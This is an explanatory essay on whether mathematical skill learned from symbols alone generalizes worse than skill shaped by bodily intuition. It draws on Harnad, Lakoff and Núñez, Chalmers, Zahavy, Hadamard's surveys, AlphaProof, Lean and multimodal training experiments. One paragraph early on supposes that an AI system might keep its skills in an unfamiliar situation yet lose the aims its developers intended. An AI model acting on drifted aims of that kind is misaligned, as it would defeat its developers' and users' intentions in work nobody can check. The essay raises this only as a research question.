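# Does mathematical competence without bodily intuition generalize worse? The evidence from people and from AI

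## What the question means and how it could be tested

Bodily intuition in mathematics is a sense of what is true or promising that comes from seeing, touching, moving or imagining objects in space. Many mathematicians describe their work in such terms. An essay in Boston Review quotes Marie-France Vignéras on the moment of understanding: "it happens suddenly: one direction becomes more dense, or more luminous". Yet computer programs that have never handled an object or moved through space now prove major theorems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, found with the AI model Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The community around the proof-checking program Lean certified the proof a day later (Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,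 2026).

The debate behind this question is much older than computers. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Isaac Newton found the new algebraic methods of his time "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea", and held that people who used them could not understand what they were doing, even if they thought they did. Newton had no way to test this, because everyone who used algebra also had eyes and hands. With AI, researchers can at least try to train a learner without pictures and then test it on problems unlike the ones it practised on.

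### Four claims

People who say that mathematics needs a body may be making any of four claims. The origin claim is that human mathematics began in bodily experience, such as counting on fingers and pacing out fields. The necessity claim is that discovery requires such experience. The generalization claim is that competence gained without bodily experience may look just as good on familiar problems but breaks down sooner on unfamiliar ones. The danger claim is that this weakness makes AI systems less safe.

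Evidence for the origin claim is weak support for the necessity claim, because a skill can stop depending on the conditions it came from. Quanta Magazine recounts that mathematicians first used algebra to solve problems they already had, then began to study its techniques for their own sake, and that calculus would have been unimaginable without it. Jutla and Sharma (2026), in *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough*, come closer to arguing for necessity. They start from the fact that even modest fragments of logic are undecidable or take too much computation to search, and propose that human mathematicians cope by matching patterns that come from nature rather than from pure reasoning. But this hypothesis is about humans, and a machine might get its patterns elsewhere, for instance from millions of earlier proofs.

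A single discovery by a system with no bodily experience would refute the necessity claim. It would not refute the generalization claim, because a learner could find one celebrated proof and its performance could still drop more than an embodied learner's on a thousand unfamiliar problems. A learner could also discover nothing and yet handle new exercises as well as old ones. Failures outside mathematics are weak evidence here. USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, describes a paper in the journal *Neuron* that attributes AI models' trouble with tasks people find effortless to the lack of a body. Those tasks require understanding the physical world, and a model could fail them and still do algebra well.

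The safety concern is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in new situations. A steep drop in performance on unfamiliar theorems does little harm if a program catches every wrong proof before anyone relies on it. The drop would matter more if the same weakness appeared in work that nobody can check automatically, or if a system in a new situation kept its skill but lost the aims its developers had tried to give it. A low mathematics score doesn't show that either of these would happen.

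### What counts as bodily intuition

Bodily intuition includes sight, touch, movement and spatial imagery, and a learner can have some of these without the others. A person blind from birth has touch and movement but not sight. A model trained on photographs gets something like sight, but no experience of changing its view by moving or of feeling an object resist its touch. Spatial imagery, the ability to hold an arrangement in mind and rotate it, is harder to place, since a learner might build it from any of the senses or perhaps from verbal descriptions. An experiment that adds pictures to a model's training therefore tests one part of bodily intuition, and finding no effect would tell us little about whether touch or movement helps.

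Not all intuition has to be bodily. Beccuti (2024), in *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition*, contrasts the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought intuition was a faculty beyond the senses that gives access to abstract objects, with Alan Turing, whose remarks tie it closely to perception. Kish Bar-On and Friedman (2026), in *Rethinking Mathematical Intuition in the Age of AI*, give a definition that doesn't require a body. They define intuition by what it does in practice, which is to orient mathematicians among possible moves and help them evaluate and make sense of the results.

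In this report, learned judgement means a trained sense of which step is promising, whatever the training consisted of. Any solver needs some, because a proof of ten steps with a hundred options at each step has 100^10 possible paths, as Asvin G. points out in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, and no computer can try them all. His example of learned judgement in a machine is AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go without any bodily experience of it. Its neural network, trained on millions of games, assigns a probability to each legal move, and a search procedure then plays out the likelier ones.

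It can be hard to tell whether solving a particular problem requires bodily intuition. A puzzle that Asvin G. discusses asks whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. They can't, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Someone who solves the puzzle this way will probably report having seen the answer. But the same argument works with numbers instead of colours. If we number the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and add the two numbers for each square, every domino covers one even sum and one odd sum, while both missing corners have even sums (2 and 16). A learner that had met only integers could find this version, so even a sincere report of having seen the answer does not show that the solution required sight.

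### How a machine learns mathematics

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. After training on enough geometry books, the model will rate "180 degrees" as very likely to follow "the angles of a triangle add up to". The network need not have seen a triangle. Symbol-only training uses only text, code or formal proofs, with no images, sensors or actions in a physical or simulated world. Such training lacks grounding, a link between a symbol and the thing it stands for that does not run only through other symbols.

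This first stage, pre-training, teaches a model to continue text as people would. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics and programming, they use "verifiable rewards", which depend on whether the result is correct (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model writes out intermediate steps and an answer, and a program compares the answer with the known one. This comparison can fail, for example when a correct solution is in an unexpected format, so developers often combine exact matching with symbolic simplification (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Because the reward no longer depends on resemblance to human writing, a model can find methods that its training text did not contain. This kind of training works best on checkable tasks, those whose results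 a program can test automatically.

Comparing final answers cannot distinguish a sound argument from a lucky one. A proof assistant can, because it checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The manual for Lean, the main proof assistant in this story, sets the standard that each step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to basic axioms and rules. Two lines of Lean look like this:

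```
example : 17 + 18 = 35 := rfl
example (m n : Nat) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := h.mul_left m
```

In each line, the statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. The second line states that for natural numbers m and n, if n is even, then m times n is even. The tutorial *Mathematics in Lean* uses the same fact as an example. A child might see why it is true by arranging pebbles in pairs, but Lean needs only the definition of "even" and a theorem already in its library. Lean also does not assess whether a result is worth having. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, "which is not interesting".

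AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, combines these elements. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first trained its network to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 single steps from human-written Lean proofs. The system then practised on about 80 million formal problems. For any unfinished proof, the network proposes promising next steps and estimates how hard the rest will be. A search procedure tries the proposed steps in Lean, and the results are used to train the network further. The system loses one point for each step, so shorter proofs score higher. As training went on, it needed far fewer search steps to solve the same share of problems, as one would expect if its learned judgement was improving. At the 2024 International Mathematical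 Olympiad, a competition for school students, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Hubert and colleagues call Lean's verdicts "grounded feedback", but they use "grounded" in a different sense from the one above, since Lean checks only symbols.

### The generalization gap

The generalization claim concerns a fall in performance, so a test has to measure a fall. Let the generalization gap be

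G = (score on familiar cases) − (score on unfamiliar cases).

Familiar cases resemble the training data. Researchers call unfamiliar cases out-of-distribution, and they call the difference between training cases and test cases a distribution shift. Suppose three learners take the same tests. A was trained only on symbols, B was trained on symbols and some experience of space, and C also had experience of space but trained for less time. The scores below are invented for illustration.

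| Learner | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: symbols only | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| B: symbols and space | 95 | 85 | 10 |
| C: symbols and space, shorter training | 80 | 68 | 12 |

A loses 25 points and B loses 10. The difference of 15 can be attributed to the experience of space if A and B had the same amount of data, the same size and the same training effort. If B had also read twice as many textbooks, the textbooks might explain the difference instead. Learner C shows why G alone can mislead. Its gap is less than half of A's, mainly because it started from a lower score, yet it does worse than A on the unfamiliar problems. The comparison is easiest to interpret when both learners start from the same score, as A and B do.

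A tester also has to decide what "unfamiliar" means. A problem can be longer than anything in training, come from another field, or need an idea that no training example used, and a learner may handle one kind of novelty but not another. With commercial models, outsiders often cannot tell which problems were familiar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited and inconsistent transparency about training data, and warns that test questions sometimes end up in that data. If the training data included the supposedly unfamiliar problems, the measured G will be too small.

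### Why no real comparison is this clean

Two learners can be matched by how much text they read or by how much computing they use, and the result can depend on which is chosen. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares text-only models with multimodal ones, which train on text plus sound, video or, in this case, images. Matching by text is the right way to test whether images help as an extra. In that comparison, average scores on text tasks nearly tie, with the multimodal models 0.1 points behind at the smaller of two sizes and 0.6 behind at the larger. To test whether images are worth the text they displace, the models should instead use the same amount of computing. The text-only models then lead by 0.5 to 3.9 points, because the multimodal ones spend 30% of their training sequences on images with text and so read less plain text.

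In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some were also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Average text scores hardly changed, but the larger models trained with images did clearly better on some tasks that contained no images. Those models had also had more training overall, which could explain the gain. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *More Than Seeing*. They kept the text, its order, the model size and the training budget identical for two learners, but replaced every image with blank filler for one of them. On spatial reasoning problems posed entirely in words, the largest model scored 44.25% with real images and 39.87% with filler, while general language scores were about equal. This is close to the comparison of A with B, but it does not measure how much scores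 fall from familiar to unfamiliar cases.

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) did measure one in *Seeing to Generalize*. Their small model read a list of coloured shapes, each with a label, and had to name the label that went with a given colour. After training on text with up to eight shapes, it was perfect on lists of that length and averaged 37.2% on longer ones, so G was 62.8 points. After further training with pictures of the shapes, still at most eight at a time, it reached 69.5% on the longer text lists, a gain of 32 points. Some of that gain may come from longer inputs rather than vision, because pictures take up more room in the model's input than short lists do. When the researchers imitated this by adding meaningless filler to the text training, a model that had seen no pictures reached 57.5%, 12 points below the model trained with pictures. Pictures and filler together gave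 83.6%, 26 points more than filler alone. The estimated benefit of vision therefore depends on which two models are compared, and this was a toy task in which the researchers controlled everything.

The systems that solve hard problems are much further from the ideal. Leading models are mostly multimodal (GPT-5, for example, processes text, images and audio), so a theorem from such a model cannot show what symbols alone can achieve. Even AlphaProof, whose own network learned from text and code, practised on problems that a version of Google's multimodal model Gemini had translated into Lean. Machines and people are not matched for effort either, since AlphaProof computed for days on its Olympiad problems, far longer than the contestants had.

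The training text also carries spatial information, because most of it comes, directly or indirectly, from people with bodies. They write that a curve rises or that a sequence approaches its limit, and they describe the diagrams they draw. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the learner with blank images still read the text that accompanied the real ones. Training a learner A with no trace of space would mean excluding nearly everything people have written, so experiments on language models measure what images add to text that already contains many descriptions of the visible world. If images make no difference, mathematics may not require spatial information, or the text may already have supplied enough of it.

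## Theoretical arguments for and against the need for a body

Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about whether symbols can replace bodily experience long before large language models existed. Most of their arguments concern whether a machine can understand its symbols or use them to make discoveries. Only a few bear directly on how well it solves unfamiliar problems.

### Symbols that lead only to symbols

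Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a first language, and the only source is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown words. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, used this example to argue that a machine confined to symbols cannot get at their meanings:

1. A symbol system manipulates its tokens by rules that depend on their shapes and ignore their meanings.
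2. Defining a token through other tokens gives it no meaning unless some of those already have one.
3. In a system with no senses, no token starts out with a meaning.
4. So the tokens mean something only to the people who interpret them, and such a system is not a good model of human thought.

Harnad's remedy was to connect the most basic symbols to the senses and ground other symbols by defining them in terms of the basic ones. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and can identify a zebra the first time they see one.

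Even if the argument is sound, a system might perform well without meaning anything. Harnad grants this in a footnote. He writes that grounding is a problem for people who want to model the mind, and that AI developers would have no reason to ask for meaning if symbols alone produced all the performance they wanted. But he expected grounding to improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. He placed mathematics with logic and chess, among the skills that seem to be symbolic.

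In another footnote, closer to the generalization claim, Harnad describes programs that answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then turn out not to "know" that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. He blames the lack of grounding. The programmer can never anticipate every such case, he argues, and adding more symbols only defines ungrounded symbols in terms of one another. But these programs used hand-written rules about everyday life. A programmer doesn't have to anticipate cases about even numbers in the same way, because the definition of "even" already covers them all.

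It is also unclear how far the 1990 argument applies to language models, which are neural networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. But Harnad added that access to all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, and a language model's training comes fairly close to such access. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad admits that he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do, but still denies that it understands. So on his view, we can no longer infer much from a system's lack of understanding about what it will fail to do.

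### Mathematics built from metaphors

In *Where Mathematics Comes From*, the linguist Lakoff and the psychologist Núñez (2000) give the body a larger role, arguing that human mathematics arises from human brains and bodily experience. They claim that people understand abstract ideas through metaphors that import ways of reasoning from sensory and motor experience, and that nearly all mathematical ideas are abstract. The main exception is an inborn ability to tell at a glance how many objects there are, up to about four.

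Beyond four, arithmetic needs a metaphor. In the simplest one, people treat numbers as collections of objects.

| Handling objects | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Collections of the same size | A number |
| A bigger collection | A greater number |
| The smallest collection | 1 |
| Putting two collections together | Addition |
| Taking objects away | Subtraction |

The metaphor carries over facts as well as words. If someone pushes together a pile of three stones and a pile of four, the result is the same whichever pile moves, so 3 + 4 = 4 + 3. Further metaphors link one part of mathematics to another. One of Lakoff and Núñez's examples is multiplication as rotation, which makes sense of a square root of −1, a number that makes no sense as a pile of stones. Multiplying by −1 rotates the number line half a turn about zero, so 2 lands on −2. If multiplying by some number i makes a quarter turn, then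 i × i must equal −1, because two quarter turns make a half turn.

Infinity is the hardest case for the theory, since nobody has handled infinitely many things. Núñez, in *Creating Mathematical Infinities*, uses the example of regular polygons whose corners all lie at distance r from the centre. A hexagon has a perimeter of 6r, and a 96-sided polygon has one of about 6.282r. The process of adding sides never ends, but people give it a final result by analogy with everyday processes that do end. That result is a circle, thought of as a polygon with infinitely many sides, with a perimeter of 2πr, or about 6.283r. Lakoff and Núñez call this analogy the Basic Metaphor of Infinity, and think it underlies infinite sets, limits and points at infinity.

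Mathematicians have objected that the metaphor does not explain when such a step is valid. A semicircle whose diameter is a segment of length 1 has length π/2, or about 1.57. If it is replaced with two semicircles half as wide, then four, then eight, the total length stays at π/2, because each replacement doubles the number of curves and halves the length of each. Yet the curves get closer and closer to the segment, which has length 1. Here, unlike with the polygons, the final length is not the one that the earlier lengths approached.

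The mathematician Bonnie Gold, reviewing the book for the Mathematical Association of America's website, MAA Online, cites this example as a sign that the step from the process to its result needs more explanation. Joseph Auslander, in American Scientist (2001), attributes the problem to the fact that two curves can lie very close together and still differ a good deal in length. The sides of the polygons come to point in the same direction as the circle beside them, whereas even the smallest semicircle rises vertically at its ends, and the metaphor includes no step for checking direction.

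Gold also found plain errors. The book derives a "first" infinitesimal, a number above zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Gold replies that no infinitesimal can be the first, because half of any infinitesimal is a smaller one. In their answer on the MAA page, Lakoff and Núñez apologise for some slips but defend this result as a consequence of the metaphor, which they present as an account of how people think, not as a theorem. If they are right about how people think, the metaphor can lead people to false mathematical conclusions.

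Auslander doubts that metaphor matters much in advanced mathematics, because concepts "acquire a life of their own" once mathematicians have developed them. He says he would like to see a metaphor for raising a real number to a complex power. Mathematicians define such powers by taking the series e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, which works for real numbers, and putting complex numbers into it. A learner could extend the formula this way without picturing anything.

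The evidence in the book is about people, so it mainly supports the origin claim. Lakoff and Núñez go further and describe a false "romance" of mathematics, in which mathematics and reason have nothing to do with bodies and machines can therefore, in principle, think. Rejecting the idea that reason is independent of the body removes one reason for believing in thinking machines, but it does not show that a machine needs a body to think.

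### New axioms and simulated sensation

A recent argument concerns discovery. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Albert Einstein could have invented general relativity, his theory of gravity. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, thinks not:

1. Nobody can deduce an axiom, because axioms are where deduction starts.
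2. Einstein could not have found his by generalizing from data, because the data gave almost no sign that Newton's theory needed replacing.
3. He found it by abduction, which means guessing what would explain a surprising observation, and he did so by imagining what an observer would feel.
4. Language models cannot simulate such sensations, so they cannot make the same jump.

The second premise has good historical support. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that a body's inertial mass (its resistance to a push) equals its gravitational mass (which determines its weight) to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a slight shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. In Zahavy's account, Einstein was motivated by the thought that someone falling off a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates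 through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. From inside the box this is just like gravity, and Einstein took it to be gravity.

Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory once it had Einstein's physical assumptions. To help AI systems arrive at such assumptions themselves, he proposes training them in simulated worlds where they can intervene, for example by cutting an elevator's cable, since he thinks watching videos of elevators would not be enough.

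The argument is weakest where it infers from Einstein's way of thinking how anyone must reach the same idea. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark, from a letter to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but one person's report cannot rule out other routes. Zahavy himself gives the example of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who was guided by a Neoplatonic belief that the Sun must be central, not by a bodily sensation. Einstein's clue was also available in symbols. Newton's theory gives a falling body's acceleration a by m_i·a = m_g·g, where m_i is its inertial mass, m_g its gravitational mass and g the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal, they cancel, and everything falls with acceleration g. Objects in the accelerating box also seem to fall at a rate that does not depend on their mass. Someone who knew only the equations could notice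 the match and guess that the two effects are the same.

Testing today's language models cannot show whether a model would pick out this coincidence from countless others, because they were all trained on text about relativity. A model trained only on text from before 1907, when Einstein had his idea, would give a better test.

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics needs jumps too, but that the thing to simulate there is "the abstract landscape of formal systems". A program can explore that landscape by trying constructions and working out what follows from them. If Zahavy is right, mathematics needs a way of exploring before proving, and learned judgement combined with search might provide one.

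### Proofs that do not depend on pictures

The argument against needing a body starts from the definition of a proof. David Hilbert, whose *Foundations of Geometry* appeared in 1899, held that a proof must follow from its axioms alone. According to a well-known story, he said that one should be able to replace points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer mugs. The axioms state only how these objects relate, for instance that any two points lie on exactly one line. A proof that uses only these relations does not depend on what anyone imagines a point to look like. A learner that has never seen a point can therefore check the proof, as the proof-checking program Lean does.

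Projective geometry makes this vivid. It adds extra points to the ordinary plane, so that even parallel lines meet. Two of its axioms are:

- Any two points lie on exactly one line.
- Any two lines meet in exactly one point.

Swapping "point" and "line" (and "lie on" and "meet in") turns each axiom into the other. The other axioms also remain true after the swap, so swapping the terms in any theorem and its proof gives another theorem and its proof. Mathematicians call this duality. Coordinates show why it works. Three numbers (x, y, z) describe a point, three numbers [a, b, c] describe a line, and the point lies on the line exactly when ax + by + cz = 0. The point (1, 2, 3) lies on the line [3, 0, −1] because 3 + 0 − 3 = 0, and the point (3, 0, −1) lies on the line [1, 2, 3] by the same sum.

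In 1640 Blaise Pascal published a theorem about a hexagon whose six corners lie on an ellipse. If each pair of opposite sides is extended until the two sides meet, the three meeting points lie on a single line. The dual theorem, which Charles Brianchon published in 1806, is about a hexagon whose six sides touch an ellipse. The three lines that join its opposite corners pass through a single point. The two diagrams look quite different, so someone who relied on them would have little reason to connect the theorems. A learner that knew the rule for swapping points and lines could write down the second theorem as soon as it had the first.

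Hilbert's view shows that a proof's validity does not depend on a picture, but it does not explain how people find proofs. Projective geometry itself drew a good deal on painters' methods for drawing in perspective, and Hilbert co-wrote a book of visual geometry, *Geometry and the Imagination*. The mathematician Paul Cohen, quoted in the essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, thought that one must "essentially forget" that all proofs end up in a formal language. So duality refutes only a strong version of the case for the body, which holds that the theorems are about something we can grasp only by seeing it.

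### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, takes on the more general claim that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses, including a sense of its own body, and has no mental imagery. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The usual proof needs no picture: multiply any list of primes together and add 1, and the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list. (From 2, 3 and 5 we get 31, which is a new prime.)

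Chalmers then argues that whatever we can coherently conceive is possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise. One possible reason is the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience. He finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and says the evidence on abstract domains such as mathematics strongly favours the view that concepts there aren't tied to any particular sense. Another is the theory that all thinking involves the body, but Chalmers thinks it more plausible that only some thinking does.

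A follower of Harnad could object that the pure thinker Chalmers imagines is only a calculator. Chalmers has replied to a similar objection, that real thinking has some hidden ingredient which machines lack, so that they do something else that merely meets all our ordinary criteria for thinking. He calls this "schminking" and says that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. It hardly matters for the generalization claim who is right, since a machine would get the same score on unfamiliar problems whether or not it really thinks. But for the same reason, the mere possibility of a pure thinker doesn't show how high that score would be.

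Chalmers accepts that visual imagery sometimes helps people with mathematical tasks, but he expects that a powerful enough language model would gain nothing on text tasks from seeing images if it received the same information in words. The experiment by Wu and colleagues does not contradict this, because the learner with blank images never received the information in the images. The toy task of Buzeta and colleagues comes closer to a counterexample, because their pictures held much the same information as the written lists, yet helped more than filler did. However, their model was small, and Chalmers's prediction covers only powerful ones.

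### The body as an inductive bias

The inductive-bias argument is the most directly relevant to unfamiliar problems. Training examples never determine which rule a learner should adopt. Suppose a learner has seen that 1 goes to 1, 2 goes to 4 and 3 goes to 9. Both x² and x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fit these examples, but the first rule takes 4 to 16 and the second takes it to 22. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data.

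Life in a body plausibly creates several such preferences, including the expectations that objects move without jumping from place to place, keep their shape when turned over, and have three dimensions. These expectations help with any problem that has the same structure. A walker who starts south of a river and ends up north of it must have crossed it, just as a continuous function that goes from negative to positive must be zero at some point. Zahavy makes a similar point when he says that Einstein's sense of gravity narrowed the set of possible axioms. He also warns that models without the right bias can fit their data but miss the structure behind it, as Vafa and colleagues found in an experiment with orbits.

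The same expectations mislead when the structure is different. Four circles of radius 1 fit in the corners of a square with sides of length 4, and a small circle fits in the middle, touching all four. In three dimensions, eight balls fit into the corners of a cube in the same way, with a ninth ball in the middle. In n dimensions, the centres of the corner balls lie at distance √n from the centre of the cube, so the middle ball has radius √n − 1. That is about 0.41 in two dimensions and 0.73 in three. In nine dimensions it is 2, and the middle ball touches the faces of the cube. In ten it is about 2.16, so the middle ball sticks out of the cube, although we would expect the corner balls to keep it inside.

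Intuition from piles of stones is also misleading about infinity. In any pile, a part is smaller than the whole. But each whole number n can be paired with the even number 2n, with none left over, even though the even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers. Galileo noticed the same puzzle with square numbers, and Núñez reports that Galileo decided not to compare the sizes of infinite collections at all. In the nineteenth century, Richard Dedekind defined an infinite set as one whose members can be paired off with those of a part of itself. He and Karl Weierstrass also led an effort to rebuild calculus on numbers alone, because they regarded geometrical intuition as a source of paradoxes.

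How much harm a wrong bias does depends on whether the learner can check its guesses. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules, one of them correct, and bodily experience leads the learner to try a certain ten first. If the correct rule is among the ten, the learner finds it after 5.5 attempts on average, compared with 500.5 in random order. If it is among the other 990, the learner needs 505.5 attempts on average, only five more than without the bias. This assumes that something rejects each wrong rule, as a proof assistant rejects a wrong proof. If the learner has to act on its first guess, a bias that doesn't suit the problem will give it the wrong answer.

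The argument therefore implies that a body helps on some unfamiliar problems and hurts on others. It also does not show that only a body can supply the helpful biases. A machine can acquire biases from its network design, its training examples or its rewards, such as AlphaProof's penalty for long proofs.

### What a learner can inherit from text

Text is another possible source, since people with bodies wrote it and it records their choices of definitions and analogies as well as their results. If a learner can pick up these choices by predicting the text, it gets some of the benefits of bodily intuition without a body. Chalmers cites studies by Ellie Pavlick and others suggesting that models trained on text about colours or spatial directions represent them in nearly the same arrangement as models that also process images.

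Harnad and Chalmers both accept that words can pass on grounding, but they disagree about who can receive it. In Harnad's example, a person who hears a zebra described as a striped horse has already seen horses and stripes. A language model has seen neither, so on his view it has nothing to attach the description to, and its verbal grounding depends on other people's senses. Chalmers thinks a chain of words leading back to the thing can be enough. For example, many of us can think about Barack Obama only because we have read or heard about him.

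This inheritance argument weakens the evidence on both sides. People who think that mathematics needs a body can explain away any theorem proved by a language model, since the model may rely on the bodily experience of the people who wrote its training text. But then they must give up the claim that each learner needs a body of its own. Their opponents can say that a learner without a body is good enough in practice, but not that symbols would have been enough if no embodied person had ever written anything. Testing that would take a system that starts from bare axioms and chooses its own definitions and questions, and even then people would have chosen the axioms.

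If a symbol-only learner inherits spatial intuition from what people have written, it should do well on problems whose spatial side people have often described, and worse on arrangements that nobody has described. An experiment could test this by comparing equally difficult problems that differ in how much has been written about their geometry.

### Why mathematics may be the easiest case

A learner without a body may lose least in mathematics. Harnad distinguishes words such as "cat", which refer to things one can point at, from words such as "if", whose use formal rules can describe completely. Only the first kind needs grounding. Formal mathematics relies heavily on the second kind, together with terms such as "even", whose meaning is fixed by definitions or axioms. No list of sentences fixes the meaning of "horse" to the same extent. Chalmers, on the opposite side of the debate, makes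 a similar division. He thinks a being without senses could have logical and mathematical concepts but could never fully grasp "red" or "walking".

Having a body may still help with some parts of mathematics. Chalmers is unsure about geometry because he suspects that part of our concept of space comes from perceiving it, though he thinks a thinker without senses could still grasp space as mathematicians describe it. Systems without bodies are also likely to be weaker at choosing which questions and definitions are worth pursuing, since no program can check the choice.

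Success in mathematics would be weak evidence that symbol-only learners could do well in kitchens, hospitals or negotiations. In those settings, words refer to things that no definition fully captures, and often nothing rejects a bad guess before someone acts on it. Failure in mathematics would be more informative, because lacking a body should matter least in formal proofs. If learners without bodies failed sooner than embodied ones even there, we should expect a larger gap almost everywhere else.

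## What mathematicians report about how they discover

Much of the case for bodily intuition rests on what mathematicians say about their own work. In *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), Jacques Hadamard, a French mathematician known for his work on prime numbers, pointed out that Hilbert's book on geometry has diagrams on practically every page, even though Hilbert removed every appeal to pictures from the logic. Hadamard had no doubt that a geometrical sense guided Hilbert throughout. He also asked his colleagues what goes on in their minds before they have a proof to write down.

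### Vague pictures

In 1902 and 1904 the journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* printed about thirty questions for mathematicians, the last of which asked what mental images they used. Hadamard complained that most of the replies came from people whose names were unknown by the time he wrote. In the 1940s he asked leading mathematicians in America the same question. Almost all said they avoided both words and algebraic signs while thinking, and used vague images instead. Most of the images were visual, but some were of movement.

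Hadamard also described what he pictured as he went through the usual proof that there are infinitely many primes. His example was finding a prime greater than 11.

| Step in the proof | What Hadamard pictured |
|---|---|
| Take the primes up to 11: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | A confused mass |
| Multiply them to get 2,310 | A point rather far from the mass |
| Add 1 to get 2,311 | A second point, a little beyond the first |
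| If 2,311 is not prime, it has a prime factor, which must be new | A place somewhere between the mass and the first point |

The pictures contain almost no arithmetic. They don't show, for example, that 2,311 is prime, which makes the second point itself the new prime. Hadamard thought this was just as well, because anything he read from a picture about divisibility would probably have been false. The images helped him hold the parts of the argument together and see it whole. He added that if he wrote the product on a blackboard, the images would vanish and the formula would take their place. This suggests that they were more a memory aid than a source of mathematical knowledge, and a learner that can write down its intermediate steps already has another memory aid.

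The best-known reply to Hadamard came from a physicist, Einstein, who wrote that the elements of his thought were "of visual and some of muscular type". Some later writers leave out the word "some", which overstates the muscular part. Einstein had to search laboriously for words at a later stage, once he could reproduce the images at will. Zahavy relies on this letter to argue that new physics requires simulated sensation. But Einstein said the essential feature of productive thought was combining elements, and he said only that the elements were visual and muscular "in my case". He also told Hadamard that he was not satisfied with his answers.

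### Discovery without pictures

Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, divided mathematicians into intuitive and logical minds. His example of an intuitive mind was Felix Klein. To find out whether a certain function exists on a given surface, Klein imagined the surface as metal, with two of its points connected to a battery. He reasoned that a current must flow, and that the way it spreads over the metal gives the function. Poincaré's example of the opposite extreme was Charles Méray, who spent several pages proving that an angle can be divided into equal parts.

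Poincaré counted Weierstrass among the logicians and remarked that his books contain no figures. Hadamard found one exception, a simple diagram on which Weierstrass based a new method for finding curves that minimize some quantity. (Weierstrass taught the method only in lectures, so he may have described the diagram in words.) The rest of the method followed from the diagram by logic, but Hadamard thought that constructing the diagram had taken intuition.

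Charles Hermite fits neither of Poincaré's groups. According to Poincaré, he "never evoked a sensuous image" in conversation, yet abstract objects seemed like living beings to him. Hadamard, his former student, reports that Hermite hated geometry and once reproached him for writing a geometrical paper. Yet Hadamard could hardly imagine a more intuitive mind. Hermite liked to begin a lecture by writing down a correct identity, and his students could not guess how he had found it.

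Hermite's example led Poincaré to conclude that there are several kinds of intuition. One draws on the senses and the imagination. Another, which he called the intuition of pure number, lets some mathematicians see the plan of an argument without any apparent help from the senses. If the descriptions of Hermite are accurate, he had excellent learned judgement and made little or no use of spatial imagery. Poincaré thought such people were rare and that mathematicians usually made discoveries through intuition from the senses, but he based this on the colleagues he knew and gave no count.

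The same person may also work differently on different problems. Hadamard agreed with Poincaré that Bernhard Riemann usually thought geometrically, but made an exception for Riemann's paper on the prime numbers, the source of the Riemann hypothesis. Geometry plays no important part in that paper, and Hadamard considered the intuition behind it the most powerful and mysterious of Riemann's career.

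Hadamard's own inquiry turned up several people who did not think in vague pictures:

- George Birkhoff visualised algebraic symbols and worked with those.
- George Pólya often found that the decisive idea came with a well-chosen word, or with a good letter for a quantity. When he taught in German he pointed out to students that z and w, the letters for a function's input and output, are the initials of *Zahl* (number) and *Wert* (value).
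- Jesse Douglas sometimes thought with the rhythm of words, keeping only the number of syllables.

Hadamard admitted that he could not understand how anyone thinks in words, though he accepted that able people do.

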